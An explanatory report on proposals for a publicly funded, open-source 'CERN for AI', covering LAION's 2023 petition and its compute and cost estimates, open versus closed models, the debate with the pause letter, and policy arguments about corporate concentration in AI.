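# Public open-source AI models as the aim of a CERN for AI

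## What a public, open-source "CERN for AI" would be

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed international AI institution that governments would jointly fund and model on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In the open-source version of the proposal, the money would pay for computers that no university could afford, and researchers would train large AI models on them. The finished models would be public, and anyone could download, study, change and build on them. LAION, a non-profit that produces open datasets and models, petitioned for such a facility in 2023. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* describes the goal as a publicly funded alternative to commercial AI, overseen by democratically elected institutions.

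The case for pooling resources starts with the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch, which is now hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. No laboratory on the proposed scale exists yet, but public money has already paid for smaller open models. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), which argues for public investment in AI, describes several from Europe.

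### CERN and the aims that borrow its name

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding treaty in 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members. They pay for shared machines, such as the Large Hadron Collider, which more than 600 institutes and universities around the world use. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each state's contribution on its national income and gives each state one vote in the governing council. It bars work "for military requirements" and requires that results be "published or otherwise made generally available". CERN Courier, the laboratory's magazine, links those two clauses to public awareness, soon after the war, of what nuclear technology had done. It adds that the founders hoped a European laboratory would slow the loss of scientists to the United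 States, a worry that European supporters of a CERN for AI would recognise.

People who invoke this history want quite different institutions. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out four possible aims:

- supplying computing power to any large AI research project;
- training frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, safely and for widely shared benefit;
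- applying AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research;
- learning how to understand and control the behaviour of AI systems.

The laboratory's needs depend on its aim. Chatham House, the London policy institute, concludes that a laboratory for safety research would probably not control the most capable systems itself, so it would depend on companies to give its researchers access. A laboratory that trains its own models avoids that dependence but needs far more computing power.

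The open-model version pursues the second aim and usually some of the first, since a computer big enough to train a large model can also serve other researchers. There is less agreement on how close the models must come to the frontier. *White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski et al., 2025) proposes one state-of-the-art "capstone" model alongside smaller specialised ones, and prioritises building a lasting capacity for open development over racing the commercial laboratories.

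The larger disagreement is over what to do with the model after training. Sastry and colleagues consider three ways for a joint project to share it. The project could answer customers' requests over the internet without releasing the model itself, transfer the model securely to licensed bodies in each member country, or publish it outright. They would publish only if the risks looked low enough, perhaps once more capable models had overtaken it. Supporters of the open version see publication as the purpose of the project. Others want the laboratory for reasons that a secret model could also serve. In *CERN for AI*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues that Europe needs the computing infrastructure to build its own frontier models for the sake of its economy, security and strategic autonomy.

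An objection to one version of a CERN for AI may not apply to another. The LessWrong essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* acknowledges that many versions are conceivable and criticizes the one its author finds politically realistic, a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leading ones. That criticism is weaker against a shared computer for academics, and it applies to the open-model version only to the extent that this version is meant to compete at the frontier.

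### How a foundation model is made

Such a laboratory would produce a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks. The model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units. Its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another, hold what it has learned. Anyone with the file of weights can run and alter the model.

Developers first collect text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and try to limit copyright and privacy violations. Much of this is human labour. In the next stage, pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, and the training program adjusts its weights to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of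 thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs).

A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, reward outputs that people prefer, and reward correct solutions where a program can check them, as in mathematics or coding. This stage takes less computation than pretraining but much skilled labour, and it accounts for a growing share of progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, uses the company's earlier K3 model as its base. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, attributes the upgrade to large-scale post-training across hundreds of fields and a change that makes processing long inputs more efficient.

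Last comes inference, the running of the finished model to answer requests, which costs computing power for as long as anybody uses it.

A shared supercomputer provides only part of what is needed to build a public AI model. It suits pretraining well, because a public computing centre can grant a project a large block of time and then move on to the next applicant. Post-training needs a standing team and continuing feedback from users, and Tan and colleagues point out that this feedback is mostly on private companies' platforms.

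The size of that block of time follows from a rule of thumb. The European Commission (2025) gives it in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run, N is the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights), and D is the number of training tokens. Six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the model takes about four more.

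Take the Commission's example of a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Then

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Elsewhere in the annex, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and that training achieves half of that. At that rate, the small model needs about 42,000 GPU hours, or a thousand chips for a little under two days, which a university could plausibly arrange. Computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a model with ten times as much of each needs a hundred times the computation. That is some 4.2 million GPU hours, or almost half a year on the same thousand chips.

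The 6ND rule describes "dense" models, which use every weight for every token. Many large models now send each token through only a fraction of the network. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates about 104 billion of them at a time, so the formula should use the smaller number. The rule also covers only a single successful run. The Commission lets developers leave exploratory research and discarded experiments out of their count, but a laboratory still has to pay for them, so a budget based on 6ND alone will be too low.

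### Closed, open-weight and fully open

"Open source" is a loose term in AI. In ordinary software, it means that people can read the source code, change it and pass it on. Most AI models called open source come with their weights and little else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven degrees of access, but three levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | Example in late 2026 | What an outsider can do | What stays out of reach |
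|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Send requests through an app or a programming interface; with some companies' models, pay to fine-tune a version | The weights; any say over changes, prices or withdrawal |
| Open-weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, within the licence | Usually the training data and training code |
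| Fully open | OLMo (Ai2, a US non-profit); Apertus, Switzerland's publicly built model | All of that, and also inspect the data and code, or repeat the training | The computing power to repeat it |

A model can move between levels. When Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the model on its launch day, Moonshot was selling online access and had only promised to release the weights. The model was closed for a little under two weeks, until the company posted the weights and it became open-weight, with the same name and abilities. BLOOM, which an international research collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer, falls between levels because it was released with weights, data and code, but its licence restricts certain uses.

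Access to a model's weights is very useful. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records on site, and speakers of a small language can adapt the model to it without asking permission. But users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The weights also don't show how the model was made. If a model does well on a medical exam, researchers with only the weights can test it on new questions, but they cannot search the training data to see whether the exam was in it. Tan and colleagues argue more generally that outsiders in this position can only observe a model's outputs, and so cannot verify its developer's safety claims.

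Private companies already release very capable weights for free. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long it takes an open-weight model to match a leading proprietary model's score, and on 3 December 2026 put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Supporters who want only downloadable weights can already get them without a treaty. A public laboratory therefore has to offer the data and code as well, or some assurance that releases will continue. Moonshot has no duty to publish its next model, and Tan and colleagues note that Meta, whose Llama models did much to popularise open weights, could also stop releasing weights or tighten its licence at any time.

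### Four things "public" can mean

That assurance depends on what makes a model public. Sieker and colleagues place AI projects on a "gradient of publicness" according to how accessible they are, what purposes they serve and who controls them. Tan and colleagues ask for public support, public access and public accountability. When comparing actual projects, it helps to ask who pays, who owns the result, who may use it and who decides.

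CERN's member states fund it, govern it through their delegates, and regard themselves as its owners. When Slovenia became a full member in June 2025, the Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia officially becomes 25th member of CERN* (2025) announced that the country was now a "co-owner" of the infrastructure. Scientists from non-member countries also work at CERN, but private citizens can only read the published results, not use the collider.

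An AI model can be public in some senses but not others. Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a private company paid for it, owns it and controls it. OLMo is more open still, but a private non-profit makes the decisions about it. AI Singapore, which *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes as a government-funded programme at the National University of Singapore, builds open models for the languages of Southeast Asia. Someone in Jakarta can use them, but the government that funds them answers to voters in Singapore. A state could also pay for, own and control a model that nobody outside its ministries can use. That model would lack public access, which matters most in the open-source version of the proposal.

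Anyone can copy an open model, so in practice its owner is whoever sets the licence. The model "belongs to everyone" to the extent that the licence lets everyone use it and the owner cannot revoke that permission. Tan and colleagues say Llama's licence fails this test because it is explicitly revocable.

People who have permission to use a model may also be unable to run it. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, and 问舟 says a single machine with consumer graphics cards has essentially no chance of running them. Tan and colleagues call weights "inert" without the computers to run them. They describe large models as impure public goods, a term from economics, and compare them to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a guide to find anything.

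Who decides is the hardest of the four to settle, and an open licence does not settle it. Somebody has to choose the training data, languages, safety tests and release date, and much of what determines a model's safety is fixed before outsiders see it. People who dislike those choices can modify a copy, but they had no say in the original. Sastry and colleagues find no widespread agreement on how a CERN for AI should be governed. Chatham House suggests CERN's council as a template, since one vote per state keeps any single member from dominating. Under that rule, Slovenia would have as much say as Germany over whether to publish a model's weights, though Germany would pay far more.

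## The 2023 LAION petition for a public supercomputing facility

LAION, a small non-profit, published its petition on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, architecture or training data. The petition asked the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia to build a research centre with at least 100,000 AI chips, where scientists would train models like GPT-4 and publish them. LAION's best evidence that the plan could work was a family of image models, some of which it had trained on a public supercomputer in Germany.

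### What LAION had built

LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, began in Germany in the summer of 2021, according to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*. Its seven founders included Christoph Schuhmann, a computer science teacher in Hamburg, and Jenia Jitsev, who led a research group at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, a public facility. Two days before the petition, the German research association Helmholtz published *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, an interview with Jitsev and a Jülich colleague, Mehdi Cherti. In it, Jitsev traces the project to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which outsiders could not inspect. The founders wanted a similar model that scientists could study properly.

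They began with data. The LAION-5B dataset pairs 5.8 billion images on the web with their captions, which LAION extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on LAION's data. (LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023, after researchers found links in it to child sexual abuse material.)

The next project was a copy of CLIP, which OpenAI had introduced in 2021. CLIP takes an image and a piece of text and scores how well they match. It is trained on large batches of captioned images, with its weights adjusted so that each image scores high with its own caption and low with the others. The trained model can then sort pictures into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. A user writes the candidate labels as text and picks the one that scores highest, which is called zero-shot classification. Image generators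 also use CLIP to interpret a user's prompt. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but kept its 400 million training pairs private, so nobody outside the company could repeat the training.

LAION and its academic partners trained their own versions with OpenCLIP, an open-source program that they adapted to run on JUWELS Booster, the part of Jülich's supercomputer with the AI chips. According to Hahn's *Open-source AI*, JUWELS Booster has about 4,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, a German public body, funded the computing time. The early runs in *LAION-5B* (2022) used 128 to 400 A100s. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used up to 1,520 and compared the results with OpenAI's. L/14 and H/14 are model sizes, and H/14 is more than twice as large. ImageNet is a standard test of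 sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and the COCO column shows how often the right photograph was among the model's top five for a caption.

| Model | Training pairs | Machine | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 400 million, private | Private | 75.5% | 61.1% |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | 2 billion, public | JUWELS Booster | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| OpenCLIP H/14 | 2 billion, public | Stability AI's cluster | 78.0% | 73.4% |

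The Jülich model tied with OpenAI's model of the same size on one test and clearly beat it on the other. It scored about a point lower on a wider set of 35 classification datasets. Jitsev said in the Helmholtz interview that models trained on free data already performed about as well as those of closed vendors such as OpenAI.

That is true of CLIP, but it is weaker evidence for public computing than it seems. The column of machines comes from Beaumont (2022), *Large Scale OpenCLIP*, which reports that H/14 was trained on a cluster belonging to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The larger model that overtook OpenAI's therefore depended on a private firm's generosity. *Large Scale OpenCLIP* also lists two Google models that scored higher on ImageNet than either H/14 or OpenAI's model, BASIC at 85.7% and CoCa at 86.3%. Google had larger models and private data. LAION also relied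 on OpenAI's work to make its dataset, using one of the released CLIP models to remove images that did not match their captions. The Jülich runs do show that academics with a public machine could reproduce a leading company's published method within two years, at a scale of hundreds of chips.

According to Helmholtz's *Jenia Jitsev*, users have downloaded open models by Jitsev and the LAION team more than 100 million times. That total includes models other than OpenCLIP, and it isn't a count of people, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly. In March 2026, LAION's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 1.71 million monthly downloads for B/32, one of the smallest OpenCLIP models, 658,000 for H/14 and 166,000 for L/14. The demand for a small model three years after its release supports the case for public models that don't compete at the frontier. But H/14,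 which came from the private cluster, had about four times the downloads of L/14, which came from Jülich.

### The demands

*Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (2023), by Schuhmann, Huu Nguyen, Robert Kaczmarczyk and Jitsev, begins by arguing that universities, government agencies and whole nations were coming to rely on a few large companies with little transparency or public accountability. It does not mention OpenCLIP.

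The petition calls for willing countries to build and fund a single international facility, comparable to CERN in scale. It would hold "a diverse array of machines" with at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators, either GPUs or chips designed only for AI. The petition gives no reason for that number, no budget, and no formula like the one in CERN's convention for dividing the bill.

Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would operate the facility, and "democratically elected institutions" in the participating nations would oversee it. That could mean parliaments, governments or a new joint council. Schuhmann was more specific a month later in an interview with the news site Sifted. Smith (2023) reports in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’* that he wanted a board of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from mid-sized businesses. Politicians and scientists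 would elect the board "without years of bureaucracy", and it would decide quickly who got computing time, subject to basic security checks. Such a board would resemble a grants committee. It might allocate computing time well, but it is quite different from the democratic oversight proposed in the petition. Under both proposals, it is unclear whether the overseers could stop a release.

The models would be open source and would handle text, images, audio, video and program code. Researchers would also get the training data, because they cannot find out what a model learned from through a company's online interface. This is close to what the first section called fully open, although Schuhmann and colleagues promise the data only to researchers. Small companies could adapt the models to their own needs and keep control of the weights and their own data. The petition does not cover where the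 training data would come from. A visitor to its web page asked about this, which was a fair question because LAION had built its own datasets by scraping the web.

The petition's last demand is for safety laboratories inside the facility, with security levels like those in biology labs. Internationally known experts would carry out high-risk work there under rules set by democratic institutions. They would study developments that, by broad scientific consensus, would predictably do serious harm, so that they could design countermeasures in time.

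### How large the machine would have been

The fastest widely sold accelerator in March 2023 was the H100. Training never reaches its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Beaumont describes the problem from runs on about 800 chips: they work in step, so if one freezes, all of them stop. An assumption of 40% of the peak is reasonable for a very large run. If the facility gave all its chips to one model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total would be

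10⁵ × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

By the 6ND rule, that much computation would train a dense model with a trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training computation, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The facility could have done fifteen times as much in three months, or repeated GPT-4's training in about six days. Less computation would be available to a single training run if the "diverse array" meant several separate machines, since a run works best on one tightly connected cluster.

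The petition asked for far more computing power than Jülich has. Cherti told Helmholtz that even comparatively small pretraining runs quickly need 300,000 GPU hours. The 90-day run would take 216 million GPU hours on chips about three times as fast as Jülich's, and JUWELS Booster would need roughly twenty years to do the same work. Jitsev, who had applied for time on such machines in Germany and the United States, told Hahn that even they were too small compared with what the industrial laboratories had. Using OpenCLIP's success with hundreds of chips to support the request for 100,000 therefore requires a long extrapolation. Both the engineering and the staff to do it would have been new to any public computing centre.

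Schuhmann told Smith the facility would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. In the slides for *Democratizing AI through community organizing*, Schuhmann puts the cost at about $5 billion for 100,000 GPUs and compares the facility to the roads, power lines and water pipes that a state provides for everyone. The higher figure is the believable one. At about $30,000 for an H100, a typical price in 2023, the chips alone would cost $3 billion, and servers, networking and buildings would take up much of the rest. A budget of $1 billion would allow $10,000 per GPU, too little to buy the chips.

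Power is easier to estimate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the rest of the server draws nearly as much, so 100,000 of them need about 130 megawatts before cooling. A 90-day run would use about 300 gigawatt-hours including cooling, which would cost $30 million at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, or about 1% of the price of the chips. Nearly all the money would go into buying the machine, which would quickly become outdated.

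Private companies soon matched the number of chips the petition requested. Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 H100s at its Colossus site in Memphis in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest operating AI data centre by September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about seven times what the LAION facility would have drawn, and newer chips do more work per watt. If a government had granted the full request in 2023 and taken three years to build the facility, it would now own a useful machine, but one well short of the frontier.

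### Open models and locked laboratories

The petition asks for models that anyone can download and for laboratories with graded security, but these aims conflict when a model is dangerous. Biology laboratories have four safety levels, based on how dangerous their organisms are, and each level is designed to keep the organisms inside. At the top level, nothing leaves without sterilisation. Laboratory security cannot contain a dangerous model once the facility has published its weights.

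Schuhmann and colleagues partly resolve this by proposing to keep high-risk work inside the secure laboratories and make the results of the safety research available to everyone. This suggests that the facility would release most models, hold back a few dangerous ones, and publish what it learned from them.

The petition never states that the facility would hold back a model. Its only test for which models count as high-risk is "broad scientific consensus". It doesn't say who would declare that a consensus exists, or what would happen when experts disagree, as they did in 2023 on most questions about AI risk. It also doesn't say whether experts would examine a model before its release. If they did, the security levels could work. But another passage says "the academic community and open-source enthusiasts" would find the dangers, which they could do only after the model was released.

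In remarks to Smith, Schuhmann seems to lean towards release. The example was an AI that could cure cancer within five years but carried a 0.001% chance of causing a disaster. Schuhmann would not decide that case alone and wanted a democratic process for it. That answer is defensible, but it leaves the hardest question to the least detailed part of the plan. The tiny risk in the example also makes the case easy. One of the options that Sastry and colleagues list falls between releasing a model and withholding it. The model would be transferred to licensed bodies in each member country, much as biologists share dangerous samples. LAION's petition includes no such intermediate option.

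### The argument with the pause letter

A week before the petition, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. If the laboratories refused, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Musk. Analytics India Magazine's *‘Pause of Giant AI Experiments’ is A Misguided Approach* reported about 20,000 signatures within weeks.

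LAION wrote its petition partly in answer to calls for a pause in AI development. On LAION's site, Schuhmann and colleagues call the idea of slowing down "understandable but untenable". The version on the petition platform, openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), uses the harsher word "misguided". Both versions argue that some companies and states would ignore a pause and carry on in secret, while researchers who work in public would obey it and lose the means to examine advanced systems. The world would then have much the same progress with less scrutiny. The petition instead proposes speeding up public research and attaching safety laboratories to it. Schuhmann told Smith that legislating a slowdown was "a lost battle", since companies such as OpenAI would continue their research even if they could not release the result as a new model.

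Supporters of a pause have a good reply based on LAION's own premise that only a few corporations can afford to train models like GPT-4. If so, a pause has to bind only those few. They need thousands of scarce chips from very few manufacturers, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town, and these are hard to hide. Public researchers would lose little. By Jitsev's account, their machines were far too small for the training runs that the letter's signatories wanted to stop, and nothing in the letter prevented them from studying existing models. A pause can also end after six months if it proves mistaken, while nobody can take back published weights. From this point of view, LAION's facility would add one more developer to the race and give its results to all the others, including the secretive ones that LAION warns about.

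Visitors to the petition's page made cruder versions of the point. One wrote on openPetition that advancing AI at all is reckless when half of machine learning researchers see at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. That figure comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, but only about a sixth of the people contacted responded, so the claim about half of researchers is too strong. Another visitor asked whether every human should have a system at home that could help design lethal substances.

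LAION's side can reply that a six-month pause, agreed in a hurry, might not have held. Inspectors can find a large cluster more easily than they can tell what it is training, and in March 2023 no government had inspectors for this. A company could also have used the pause to improve its methods on smaller models, then jumped ahead when it ended. These points are much weaker as reasons to build a 100,000-chip facility, which would have taken years to open and could not have examined anything in the meantime. The companies did not pause and the governments did not build the facility, so neither side's prediction was tested.

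A third position, which deserved more attention than it got, appears in a comment on the petition's page under the name of Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher in Oregon. The commenter agrees that the world needs such a facility but objects that the petition oversells large language models, which were too untruthful for most uses at the time. On this view, a public laboratory should fund a variety of approaches rather than copy what companies were already doing.

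### Signatures, reactions and later letters

LAION aimed to collect 10,000 signatures in three months. The petition had about 2,000 early in the campaign, roughly half of them from the EU according to The Decoder, and finished with 3,627.

It is unclear whether any government received the petition. According to openPetition's page, the petitioner did not hand it in, but the timeline on the same page marks it as submitted on 1 June 2023 and then as failed. LAION was still collecting signatures until 28 June, so the first account is probably accurate. Handing it in would not have obliged anyone to act. The EU's official procedure, the European Citizens' Initiative, requires a million signatures before the Commission has to respond.

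The petition did better with researchers than with the public. Hahn's list of supporters includes Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli, AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, and David Ha, then head of strategy at Stability AI. Critics noticed the connection to Stability AI, which had built its product on LAION's data, had lent LAION its chips, and stood to gain from free models funded by taxpayers.

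Open Future, a European think tank, welcomed the petition two weeks later. Its director, Alek Tarkowski, saw two kinds of democratisation in it: democratic control over AI development and open access to the technology. He argued that Europe should build public capacity as well as regulate companies. He also addressed the objection that open release is irresponsible, which OpenAI had given as a reason for closing its models. In LAION's plan, elected institutions would ensure responsible use. This relies heavily on an oversight body that the petition mentions in only half a sentence.

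Analytics India Magazine was more critical, reporting that many people would not trust LAION with a safety institution after it had scraped artists' work without credit. It also pointed out that Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion openly with a ban on certain images, which developers had found ways around. This suggests that publishing a model like GPT-4 might create problems faster than volunteers could fix them. The magazine complained that the plan covered only the EU, the UK, Canada and Australia. The petition also names the United States and "other willing countries", but no country in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

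LAION soon appealed to the European Parliament, which was then amending the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. LAION feared that new duties for foundation models would be too heavy for open-source developers. LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), dated 28 April, announced a letter to the Parliament backed by ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, and the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies. In *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, LAION asks for rules that open-source developers can reasonably follow and requirements in proportion to a model's actual risk. It also repeats the petition's request, asking the EU to set up large public supercomputing facilities where researchers can study open foundation models at scale.

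The new version is more modest. It drops the figure of 100,000 accelerators without giving another, and the EU would act alone. It replaces the safety laboratories with a "sandbox environment", an isolated system where experts would test the highest-risk models under strong security. Scientists would again identify those models by broad consensus, and LAION again does not say whether they would be published after the tests.

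LAION got part of what it wanted on regulation. The AI Act, which took effect in 2024, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP falls into this category. A full 90-day run at LAION's proposed facility would have used thirty times that much compute, so its flagship model would have faced the stricter rules.

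LAION then gave public computing lower priority. Its second letter, *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, does not include it. The letter, supported by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes that the EU reward companies for publishing their base models while letting them keep specialised versions private, and that the law regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

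In November 2025 LAION signed Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter to the French president, the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission. One of its five requests concerned computing power. The EU was by then setting up "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that support AI developers, and the signatories asked for reserved capacity at these centres and less paperwork to get it.

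## Public AI proposals and the argument from corporate concentration

LAION asked governments for a single supercomputer. In 2024 and 2025, policy groups in the United States and Europe argued more broadly for "public AI", meaning AI systems and infrastructure that taxpayers fund, anyone can use and public institutions oversee. The groups agree that a few companies have too much control over AI, but disagree about whether governments should own the alternative or pay others to build it.

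### State-owned models or a wider ecosystem

The clearest case for state ownership is *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University. It argues that the US government should build its own data centres, train its own models in them and hire the engineers to do it, and that it should regulate private AI companies like public utilities. Existing American programmes fall short of the paper's standard. For example, the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives academics computing time, depends on contributions from the dominant AI companies.

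Sitaraman and Pascal's plan is aimed at national security, and they deliberately leave aside whether models should be open or closed. They accept that a public option might serve only the government. If a superintelligent system ever appeared, they would rather government officials encountered it first, in a closed and classified facility. A government could carry out the full plan without publishing any models, so a supporter of "public AI" may have no interest in an open-source CERN for AI.

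The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of researchers and technologists, defines public AI by three features. Everyone should have access to essential AI tools, free or at cost. The public should have ultimate control over their development. The results should be permanent public goods, with lasting funding and protection against private takeover. The network gives states a leading role but also relies on public-spirited developers and ordinary citizens, and it does not insist on state ownership.

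Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024) compares public AI to the buses that share the road with private cars. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wants a parallel ecosystem with non-commercial incentives. It estimates that non-profit laboratories had put nearly $1 billion into open-source AI by then, compared with hundreds of billions for private AI. Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* argues that companies will concentrate on a narrow set of profitable uses and neglect others, such as detecting illegal mines. Besides public money, Mozilla has asked lawmakers for antitrust action and protections for workers, as Tech Brew (2024) reported.

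Open models matter most in the European proposals. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, the white paper that introduced the gradient of publicness, make three recommendations:

- strengthen fully open models and the open-source software around them;
- provide public computing power for developing and using open models;
- invest in people who can build and adopt them.

The aim is for the world always to have at least one fully open model nearly as capable as the best proprietary systems. Sieker and colleagues want new public institutions to coordinate universities, non-profits and companies rather than have the state build everything, because they doubt that governments can escape their dependence on commercial chips and computing. They criticise Mozilla for seeking an ecosystem independent of both corporations and governments without a strategy for achieving it.

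Tarkowski and Sieker, who both co-wrote the white paper, published *European Public AI* in January 2026. They treat AI as a "normal technology", a phrase that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularised in 2025. They expect its effects to be far-reaching but gradual, and they worry more about Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers than about superintelligence or extinction. They also point out that money spent on AI is unavailable for other purposes, and that the benefits remain unproven. Even so, they want the EU to fund a family of permanently open models at or near the frontier, perhaps with partners such as the UK, Canada, South Korea, Brazil and India.

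These positions are in some tension. If AI is an ordinary technology, a government can wait and get last year's abilities cheaply. If it is not, staying near the frontier matters more, but publishing whatever the project builds is also more dangerous. The pace of AI progress in 2026 has made the "normal technology" premise harder to defend. Tarkowski and Sieker's argument about dependence is better and does not rely on that premise.

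### The argument from concentration

The proposals share an argument in four steps:

1. A few companies control the computing power, data and models that AI requires.
2. Other businesses, universities and governments depend on those companies.
3. The companies can therefore raise prices or withdraw access.
4. A public alternative would give users somewhere else to go, and would give regulators a yardstick for judging private firms.

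The evidence for concentration is strongest in hardware. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and most AI developers rely on its CUDA software, which makes changing supplier expensive. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than 65% of the cloud market in Europe and worldwide, according to Tarkowski and Sieker. The cloud companies also finance their customers. Large technology companies provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. Sieker and colleagues cite an estimate that AI start-ups paid cloud providers most of the capital they raised, and as much as 80–90% in early funding rounds.

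Established companies have a less obvious advantage in data. The first large language models learned from web pages that anyone could copy. Website owners have since begun to block the programs that collect text for AI training, so newcomers can collect less text than the established companies did. Those companies also keep what people type into their products.

The premise of corporate concentration is weakest for models. By June 2025, developers had trained 33 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and only two of those were European, both from the French company Mistral. Tarkowski and Sieker offer this as evidence of concentration, but it is better evidence of where developers are than of how few there are. A lead in computing power also doesn't guarantee a lasting lead in models. Sieker and colleagues acknowledge that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, can reproduce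 much of the large model's ability at far lower cost. They also describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched leading models despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy. DeepSeek still had about 50,000 GPUs and an estimated $1.6 billion of infrastructure, so a newcomer could enter the market but needed a lot of money to do it.

European organisations spend €264 billion a year on cloud services and software, and 83% of that goes to American providers. This is evidence of dependence, but the total covers far more than AI. A company that sends questions to one firm's model can often switch to a competitor's in days, while moving its data and software out of a cloud can take years. Researchers have less choice than companies. Public supercomputers must serve many sciences besides AI and rarely have capacity for running finished models, so academic and non-profit AI projects usually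 rely on corporate machines.

Companies have already withdrawn access to AI. Tan and colleagues note that Alibaba ended free use of its programming tool Qwen Code in April 2026, and that Llama 4 will reportedly be the last of Meta's Llama models. In 2024 Meta kept a new version of Llama out of the EU, which the Public AI Network cites as a case of a company leaving a regulated market rather than changing its plans. Sitaraman and Pascal point to Elon Musk's withholding of Starlink satellite service to prevent a Ukrainian attack, and do not want one contractor to have that kind of power over military AI. Companies also restrict how customers use their models. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid using its models' output to develop competing models.

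The Public AI Network predicts that AI prices will rise, based on search engines, app stores and social media, where companies attracted users, locked them in, and then raised prices or let quality decline. So far, AI prices have been falling fast. They could rise later if users become locked in, but that is less likely while several companies sell similar models.

A public alternative would restrain prices by giving customers a fallback. Suppose a task costs c on the public model, and the public model's worse answers cost the customer a further d. The highest price p that a private company can charge before the customer leaves is

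p = c + d

If the public model costs one cent per task and its extra mistakes compared with a private model cost nine cents, the private company can charge up to ten cents. If the public model improves until its extra mistakes cost one cent, that limit falls to two cents. A weak public model therefore protects only customers with easy tasks, which is the best economic reason for wanting a public model near the frontier.

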